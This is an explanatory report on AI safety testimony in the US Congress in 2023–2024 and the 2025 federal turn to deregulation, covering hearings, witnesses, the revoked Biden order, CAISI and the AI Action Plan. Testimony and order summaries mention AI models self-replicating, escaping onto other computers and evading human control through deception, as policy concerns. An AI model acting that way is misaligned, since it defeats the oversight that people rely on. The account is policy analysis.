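# AI safety testimony and safety bills in the US Congress after the 2025 turn to deregulation

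## How Congress took testimony on AI in 2023 and 2024

AI safety testimony is evidence that witnesses give to the US Congress about severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as its use to build weapons or the loss of human control over it. Congress heard a good deal of it in 2023 and 2024 from company heads, academics and former employees of AI companies, and senators from both parties discussed writing laws in response. In 2025 the federal government turned toward deregulation and competition with China. Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate rejected the attempt 99 to 1. In 2026 serious AI incidents changed the debate again. It is hard to judge whether safety testimony faded after the 2025 turn, or moved to other witnesses and committees, without knowing how much there was before and what came of it.

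In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. Republicans control both chambers in the 119th (2025 and 2026). The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees, and chairs have great influence over which subjects get a hearing and which bills get a vote.

### Who testifies

A witness needs an invitation from a committee to testify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan staff who do research for Congress. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then sends a letter with the subject, the date and any limit on speaking time. The committee may subpoena someone who declines, though this happens mostly in investigations. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they can choose witnesses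 who all hold the same view.

In both chambers, the minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of its members on the committee ask in time. It rarely needs to use this right. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls the House rule, which dates from a 1970 law, a "backstop" because the majority usually negotiates and invites the minority's witnesses anyway. When the minority does invoke the rule, the chair still sets the day and decides whether its witnesses testify individually or as a panel, and the committee can hold them to the announced subject. A witness list is therefore mostly the majority's choice, though it usually includes at least one name from the minority. This makes it good evidence of what the majority wanted to hear, but poor evidence of what experts in general believed.

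Witnesses testify in writing and in person. Their written statements are due in the Senate at least a day before the hearing and can be long. The one that the computer scientist Stuart Russell submitted in July 2023 takes up about twenty pages of the printed record. At the hearing, witnesses give a short oral version and then answer questions in timed rounds, which were seven minutes per senator in the AI hearings of 2023. Afterwards, senators can send further questions in writing, and the chair can add letters from outsiders to the record. After one AI hearing in May 2023, the additions included letters from Stability AI and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, and a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, none of whom had to answer questions.

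### From a bill to a law

A hearing does not change the law, and many hearings concern no particular bill. The process of making a law starts when a member introduces a bill and the chamber refers it to a committee. The committee's chair may hold a hearing on the bill and may then schedule a markup, a meeting where the committee amends the bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chamber's leadership then decides whether to schedule the bill for consideration on the floor. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The other chamber must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it.

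Members introduce well over ten thousand bills in each Congress, and a few hundred become law. Most die in committee without a markup, so a safety bill's failure there is weak evidence of whether Congress has turned against the idea. Better evidence includes who sponsors the bill, whether it gets a markup, and whether its contents reappear in another bill that Congress has to pass.

### The Oversight of AI hearings

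Witnesses gave the best-known safety testimony of the 118th Congress to the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority. They held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024.

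Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on May 16, 2023, by playing a recording in which software imitating his voice read remarks written by ChatGPT, which had been public for less than six months. Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, then asked the senators to regulate his industry. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading to be regulated. The most useful part of the transcript, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), is where John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, lost patience with general concepts and demanded two or three specific rules from each witness.

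Altman wanted a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and to revoke licenses when needed. He also wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and audits of the results by independent experts. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, proposed a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also called for an agency that could recall products already in use, and for money for safety research. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both of them about the agency. IBM favored "precision regulation", in which existing regulators would enforce rules for particular high-risk uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Lindsey Graham, a South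 Carolina Republican, was baffled by this and pressed her until she conceded that some tools might need a license.

The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham among four senators who backed a federal AI agency that day, along with the Democrats Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker. Mazie Hirono, another Democrat, could not see how licensing would work for something so vast. Altman answered that existing models did not need licensing. He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human in all areas.

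Senators spent much of the hearing on subjects other than severe harm, including elections, local newspapers and whether OpenAI had trained a music model on Garth Brooks. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Altman replied about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but did not say how.

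The second hearing, on July 25, was much more specific. Its witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei presented evidence of a kind Altman had not offered, from a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that current models could fill in a few of these, incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating, he thought there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips, to make new models pass safety tests before release, with government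 experts and third parties among the testers, and to pay for research on how to test, because the methods were immature. The forecast came from a company with an interest in the subject, but it gave a timeframe, so others could later check it.

Bengio and Russell talked about controlling AI. Bengio had believed human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within years or decades. He asked for licenses, independent audits and a large increase in safety research. He also asked for work on defenses against rogue AI systems, arguing that no regulation would be perfect. He wanted the world to spend at least as much on all this as on making AI more capable. Russell supported third-party testing, licensing and a national agency. He also asked for a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, a mandatory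 off switch for systems that break into other computers or replicate themselves, and the recall of systems that break the rules.

By then Blumenthal had come to support a regulatory agency. He told the witnesses that he wanted to use the hearing "to write real laws, enforceable laws". He said the safety commitments that seven companies had just made at the White House were unspecific and unenforceable. Hawley was gloomier about legislation, complaining in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the July hearing, of endless talk about the big technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" toward a vote on the Senate floor. His own questions showed his interest in those companies. He began by asking Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned, although the witnesses included three of the field's most prominent voices on catastrophic risk.

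### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In early September 2023 the two senators published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, an outline for a bill with no legal text. The version from Senator Blumenthal's office has five parts, starting with a licensing scheme. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models (the example given is GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model) or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would need programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit them, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

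The second part, on liability, would let both the oversight body and private citizens sue AI companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would also clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, does not protect AI companies. The remaining parts dealt with export controls against China, Russia and other adversaries, with transparency about training data and model limits, and with protections for consumers and children.

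The outline recognizably follows what Altman, Bengio and Russell had asked for, but it barely addresses severe harm. It mentions election interference, deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, but not biological weapons or loss of control. The senators also left open who would need a license. They did not set a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model falls under the rules, as later bills commonly did to identify frontier models, the most capable of their time.

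At the third hearing, on September 12, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog discussed the outline. Blumenthal said, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). He hoped to have legislation by the end of the year, but the year ended without it. A year later, the policy database AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) still listed the framework as a proposal.

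Congress also heard testimony on AI safety outside Blumenthal's hearings in these years. On the same September day, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on transparency in AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists two industry associations, a university dean and the head of a human rights group as witnesses. A week later, Jeff Alstott and Dewey Murdick testified to a Homeland Security subcommittee on technological threats to national security (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Licensing had also come up in the Republican House. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, notes that its executive director told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

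### The insiders of September 2024

The subcommittee's fourth and fifth hearings, in the first half of 2024, covered journalism and election deepfakes. It returned to the subject of severe harm on September 17, 2024, with four witnesses, none of whom represented a major AI developer. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until the upheaval of November 2023, and William Saunders had resigned from its technical staff. The other two were Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, who advised a California initiative on technology and democracy.

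Much of the case for regulation in 2023 came from chief executives, but in 2024 it came from people who had stopped trusting them. Saunders told the senators he had left OpenAI because he lost faith that it would make responsible decisions about AGI, which he thought plausible within three years. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) describes long periods when security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models. He also said that a model OpenAI had announced days earlier could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and that it was the company's first system to show steps toward that risk. The team responsible for controlling more powerful systems, he said, no longer existed, and its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources. He asked for third-party testing before and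 after release, legal protection for whistleblowers, and the independent oversight body proposed in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, focused on the gap between what AI companies believed and what Washington thought they believed. Policymakers tended to treat AGI as science fiction or marketing, while many of the people building it thought it could be extremely dangerous and expected it within 10 or 20 years, some within one to three. Her requests, which she called "light-touch", were more modest than Altman's sixteen months earlier and did not include licensing AI models. She wanted developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their testing, risk management and incidents. She also asked for licensed auditors, whistleblower protection, clearer liability and more technical staff in government.

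Toner also answered two objections to regulation. Companies often argued that it was too early to regulate because the science of AI safety was so young. She replied that this did not stop them from building more capable systems and selling them to hundreds of millions of people. Others argued that any regulation would give China the lead. Toner, who had studied Chinese AI, thought this argument much weaker than it looked, since China was imposing AI rules of its own, faced economic difficulties and was far from overtaking the United States.

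According to the news report *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*, Harris told the senators that companies called for regulation in public while their lobbyists tried to block or weaken every AI bill. He added that a clear national law would help AI companies, which would otherwise end up in court over 50 different state laws. In 2025 the industry's allies made a similar complaint about state laws to argue for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

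### An analysis of all six hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the whole series, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then read the testimony in passages of one to six lines. She grouped the passages into themes and wrote memos on the ideas about AI that participants seemed to share.

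Leach found three assumptions in the hearings. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits, which senators tended to repeat without the witnesses' qualifications. Altman had said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not; Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among its productive uses. The second was that AI is inevitable, so no one can sensibly try to stop or slow it. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies build American values into their systems and that the country must keep its lead over China. In her view, these assumptions serve the industry and crowded out discussion of present harms such as discrimination, scams and damage to the environment.

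Her witness table includes one public official, New Hampshire's secretary of state, and nobody from a federal agency, a labor union, or a consumer or civil rights group. Her claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry is less well supported. In one place she puts industry at ten of sixteen participants, but her table has 21 names, and she labels only eight of them solely as technology industry. The number rises to eleven with Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell, whom she lists as partly industry, and to thirteen with Toner and Saunders, who had left the industry. Counting Bengio and Saunders as industry representatives hides the difference between witnesses who speak for the industry and those who don't, which matters for safety testimony.

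Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators took them up, but in her two examples of inevitability, the senator spoke first. Booker said in May 2023 that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and Dally of Nvidia used the same image in September. She also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI development or limit the companies' power, but both had proposed requiring companies to have a license to operate. She is right that Blumenthal dismissed a pause in development. She chose her quotations as representative, but she doesn't report how often each theme occurs or describe a second reader checking her coding.

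Still, the finding about nationalism is useful because it shows that the argument about China that dominated 2025 was already common in 2023, in hearings that a Democrat chaired. Her table also gives a rough measure of safety testimony at what many remember as its height. Seven of the 21 witnesses, in three of the six hearings, discussed severe harm. Amodei, Bengio, Russell, Toner and Saunders made it central to their testimony, while Altman and Marcus discussed it among other things.

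### Closed forums and two reports

Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, together with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. The first took place the day after Blumenthal's third hearing, and its guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other company heads. Participants took no oath and there was no public transcript, though many submitted written statements. One of the last forums was about long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios", so senators received some of the period's safety evidence outside formal testimony.

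The four senators published their conclusions as a roadmap in May 2024. Its most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defense. On risk, the senators mostly encouraged committees to consider legislation. The National Journal headlined its article *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*, which was accurate because the group had left most of the work of writing a bill to the committees.

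A House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats published its own report that December. It made 89 recommendations and favored an incremental approach in which existing regulators would each handle AI in their own sector. Montgomery had argued for a similar approach on behalf of IBM in May 2023, but Altman, Marcus and most of the senators who addressed the question disagreed.

### What became law

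Congress enacted almost nothing the safety witnesses asked for. When the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, no federal law required a license to develop an advanced AI model, a safety test before its release or an independent audit. There was also no AI oversight body and no whistleblower law for AI companies. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a short bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, but when Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent in December 2023, Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected.

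The Future of AI Innovation Act got further than most AI bills. It would have permanently established in law the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department that tested advanced models by voluntary agreement with their developers. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it never reached a floor vote.

Participants gave different explanations for why no AI safety law passed. Durbin thought the Senate was built to slow things down and was ill suited to fast-moving technology. Hawley blamed the leaders of both parties, and Harris blamed lobbyists. Any of these could be true, but most bills fail in a divided Congress anyway, and it is not clear from the record which explanation mattered most. Prominent witnesses and bipartisan goodwill were plentiful in these years, but they were not enough to get a safety law passed.

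The only binding federal safety rules came from the president. An October 2023 executive order required the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In September 2024, Toner urged the senators to put such reporting requirements into law. Congress did not, so the next president could cancel them without its approval.

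## The executive branch changes course, January to July 2025

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified. A new president could cancel the rules in it, and Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His administration worked out a replacement over the next six months. The new policy also mattered in Congress, because his party controlled both chambers. It kept more of the government's safety work than the administration's language suggested, but dropped most of the compulsory parts.

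### What Biden's order required

The White House's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applied its strictest rules to "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. The definition covered both the weapons misuse that Amodei had described to senators and the loss of control that worried Bengio and Russell.

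Companies developing such a model, or intending to, had to keep the government informed about their training plans and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who held the finished model's parameters, or weights, and how they guarded them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws the way an attacker would. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or a model's ability to replicate itself. Altman had suggested a test of self-replication to the Senate that May.

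Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so the order relied on the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power if its machines sat in one data center, had fast network connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Knowing where these clusters were would therefore give the government a good idea of who could quickly train a model above the threshold.

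These measures were weaker than what the 2023 witnesses had asked for. The reporting rules did not require a license, an outside audit or a passing test result. A company whose tests showed that its model could help someone build a weapon had to tell the government and describe what it had done in response, but it could still release the model.

Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to have the Commerce Department propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Congress wrote neither law with AI in mind, and neither required a president to use it this way.

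The order also gave federal agencies many tasks. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests and to extend its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, to generative AI. The Energy Department had the same deadline to develop and start carrying out a plan for tools that test whether models can produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Other agencies had to assess risks to critical infrastructure and try out AI for finding flaws in government software. Much of the rest of the order concerned discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and consumer protection, which made it a target for Republicans who did not particularly object to testing for bioweapons.

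### The revocation and the review

Trump revoked the order with one line in a long list. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the US Code with its notes, identifies that line as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), opens with complaints about diversity programs and border policy. It rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

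The White House gave its reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It does not discuss severe harm, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order. This second order started a review, but Trump later treated it as the one that revoked Biden's order in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued that December.

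Trump's science adviser, his adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that might conflict with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where appropriate and lawful, and grant exemptions in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

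The companies' duty to report ended with Biden's order, but work that agencies had already done did not disappear with it. Most of the deadlines for safety tasks had passed by the end of July 2024, though that does not show that agencies met them. NIST published its guide to generative AI that month. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

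Several parts of the old policy also stayed in use under Trump. His administration kept NIST's risk framework, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power, and the council of agencies' chief AI officers. The budget office issued new memoranda, so agencies still had rules on using and buying AI. The AI Safety Institute kept its name for another four months. Biden's last AI order, signed in January 2025 and dealing with data centers, remained in force until July 23.

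### Vance in Paris

On February 11, Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris. It was the third in a series that began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, but Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said AI must stay free of ideological bias and would make workers more productive rather than replace them.

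Vance briefly criticized European rules on online content and privacy, and the Los Angeles Times headlined its report *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025), which cited Reuters.

In one passage, Vance said that the demands for the most aggressive regulation very often came from companies with an established position in the market. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. That is a fair question to ask about Altman's testimony to Congress, since he had asked senators to license his own industry. It applies much less to the testimony of Bengio and Russell, who were academics, or of Saunders, who had quit OpenAI and was asking for outsiders to check its work.

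Miles Brundage made a similar point in *Emergency blog post*, written at the Paris airport. Brundage, who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, shared Vance's worry about regulatory capture. But he noted that people outside the large technology companies were also warning of serious risks, and that company heads and staff kept raising the alarm under Trump even though they had little to gain from it.

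Vance's line most hostile to safety was that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. But he also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. Near the end, he compared AI to a sword of the Marquis de Lafayette's, dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. He added that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window, but focus matters".

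Brundage thought these remarks suggested that Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, though he admitted he was reading between the lines. His interpretation is generous, because Vance mentioned surveillance, propaganda and stolen technology, but not biological weapons or loss of control.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

No law protected the AI Safety Institute, because the bill to establish it permanently had expired at the end of the 118th Congress. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name, as Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, noted in March.

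In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he said CAISI would make sure that AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Writing at the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) found the two statements somewhat contradictory in *Safety secure innovation*.

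The statement also lists CAISI's duties. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would help industry develop voluntary standards. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, and check adversaries' systems for backdoors, hidden features that give an outsider access or control. It would represent the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

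Most of this work was not new. Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse* reported that Biden had directed the Commerce Department in October 2024 to lead voluntary, unclassified safety testing of frontier models before release. The risks to be tested already included chemical and biological weapons. The institute could never compel companies to hand over models, so CAISI lost no power by relying on agreements. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue, with more attention to the potential of commercial systems.

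The statement adds lobbying against foreign regulation, which is an odd job for a body that tests models and could make its results look less independent. It doesn't mention testing models before their release, although CAISI could still agree to this with a developer. It also doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control, except perhaps in the case of "covert, malicious behavior" by foreign ones. A focus on "demonstrable" risks could exclude loss of control altogether, because Bengio and Russell's warnings about it were forecasts about future systems.

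### The AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers published their action plan on July 23. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, it has 28 pages and more than 90 recommended actions, and its main staff drafter was Dean Ball, an adviser in the White House science office. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as a race that the United States must win, as it won the space race. In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary for the legal publication Lawfare, Ford (2025) noted that the plan treats dominance in AI as a foundation of national security.

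The plan has three pillars. The first, innovation, covers removing regulations, supporting open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), and using AI in government and the military. The second, infrastructure, covers faster permits for data centers and chip factories and more electricity to run them. The third, international diplomacy and security, includes exporting American AI to allies, tightening controls on chips for adversaries, and working on weapons risks. Most recommendations have a named lead agency, but few have deadlines, and none has the force of law by itself.

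The plan directed agencies to identify and repeal federal rules that "unnecessarily" hindered AI. It also called for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden, in case their legal theories burdened AI companies. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, although CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

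The plan's passage on state AI laws came three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing them. The administration now proposed to influence those laws through federal funding instead. Under the plan, federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations" that waste it, but Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The plan defines neither term. The budget office would work with agencies that have discretion over AI-related funds so that they considered each state's "regulatory climate" and limited funding where its rules might make an award less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

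The funding condition was milder than a moratorium, since a state could keep its law and accept the loss of some funding. The size of that loss would depend on how broadly agencies interpreted "AI-related". CSET thought the passage echoed the moratorium and was unsure whether an executive-branch effort would meet as much resistance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards, warned in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* that the condition could alienate Republicans who valued state autonomy, but it liked much of the rest of the plan.

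### The plan's safety content

The parts it liked were scattered through the document under headings about research, cybersecurity and defense. The section closest to the safety testimony of 2023 is in the third pillar, where the White House warned that the most capable models could soon create new dangers to national security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It reasoned that because American companies were ahead, the dangers in their models would probably soon appear in adversaries' models. CAISI was to evaluate the American models with help from their developers and from agencies with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. Federal agencies were also to recruit leading AI researchers so that the government could keep doing these evaluations.

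Amodei had made a similar proposal to Congress in July 2023, when he suggested that government experts be among those testing new models. He also wanted testing to be a condition of release, but the plan does not require this.

A section in the first pillar covers interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces a given output. Control research is meant to keep AI systems within limits that people set, and robustness research to make them harder to trick or manipulate. The plan states that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", which makes their behavior hard to predict and the systems difficult to use where lives are at stake. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would start a program on all three subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.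 Academics would also take part in a hackathon to test systems for security flaws and other weaknesses.

This is safety research by any ordinary definition, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* calls interpretability a subfield of AI safety. But in the plan the administration justified it on military grounds, arguing that the armed forces cannot rely on systems they do not understand, whereas Bengio worried that such systems might act against people in general. The same research could help with both problems, though a program meant to make AI usable in defense may not study the failures that concern civilians most.

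The plan went further on biology than on any other safety issue. Someone who wants to build a pathogen from its genetic sequence needs the genetic material, which companies make to order. The administration proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. Biden's order had also tied research funding to screening, but had suggested that a supplier's attestation could serve as proof. Trump's plan called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", which made it stricter on this point than the policy it replaced. Suppliers would also share data about suspicious customers. The requirement would not cover buyers without federal funding, and it put no duty on AI developers.

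The AI Action Plan also called for agencies to help AI companies protect their work from hackers and insiders, to whom Saunders had described OpenAI as vulnerable. New standards would require military and intelligence data centers to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center to share information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure, and the government would add AI failures to its existing plans for responding to cyber incidents.

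### Dropped, or recast as national security?

Many observers concluded that the administration had abandoned safety. Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* that CAISI's new name marked a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Raj Korpan, in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, saw a "troubling shift away from safe, accountable AI". That September, the FedScoop report *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* described the plan as putting innovation ahead of guardrails and safety.

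Some supporters of the new policy described the change in similar terms. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the Paris speech as a "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation. Richards welcomed it as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

Several people who worked on AI risk saw more continuity. In Paris, Brundage had called security "in some respects 'the new safety'", because it too had been neglected and needed early investment. He thought security was less ideological, though, and so could win support from both parties. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation that called the change to CAISI a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".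 LawAI, a legal research institute, was "particularly excited" about the AI Action Plan's sections on frontier risks and interpretability. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was pleased that the administration was taking AI security and reliability seriously, according to IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*.

Both groups' judgments have weaknesses. Carvao published his second article on July 3, before the plan came out, so he could not consider its safety content. Wildeford's institute hoped to keep working with the administration, which gave it a reason to be polite. Korpan's more specific criticism is stronger. The plan gave the National Science Foundation a large part in research and testing while the administration was, in his word, "gutting" the agency. A recommendation to study interpretability is worth little if the agency meant to fund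 the work lacks the money.

The government recast its work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models but continued all of it, and it proposed a tougher rule on genetic screening. Biden's order had required AI developers to report their training runs and test results, but by July 2025 the executive branch had not replaced those duties with anything compulsory.

Loss of control is harder to classify. In 2023, a model's ability to evade human oversight was one of the dangers that could bring its developer under the reporting rules. Two years later, control was a research topic, studied to make AI more useful to the military. Witnesses who testified to the new Congress about bioweapons or Chinese theft were therefore raising subjects on the administration's agenda, while those who asked for mandatory testing or warned that AI systems might escape human control had much less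 support in that agenda.

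## Who testified in 2025, and how the witness lists changed

The Congress that took office in January 2025 heard a lot of testimony about AI, most of it about expanding the country's AI capacity. Committees asked how the country could build data centers, power them and stay ahead of China, and they invited witnesses who worked on those problems. Witnesses raised the risk of severe harm less often than in 2023, and sometimes did so at hearings called for other purposes.

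### Energy and competitiveness in April

On April 1, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on data centers and their power use, titled "America's AI Moonshot". Nimitz Tech, a newsletter that summarizes hearings, lists four witnesses. The majority invited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Josh Levi of the Data Center Coalition and Mark Mills of the National Center for Energy Analytics. The minority invited Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen.

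A House Science subcommittee followed on April 8 with "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", a hearing on the Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed Washington in January because it came close to the best American models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute testified. According to the institute's *Testimony in Review*, the hearing was about national security and the contracts, documents and financial records that DeepSeek could collect from its users.

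The full House Energy and Commerce Committee met the next day for "Converting Energy into Intelligence", a hearing on AI, the power it needs and the country's ability to compete. In his *Opening Statement*, the chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, said the idea came from a talk at the Library of Congress by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, about a book Schmidt had written with Henry Kissinger (Guthrie, 2025). Guthrie left thinking that all of Congress should hear it.

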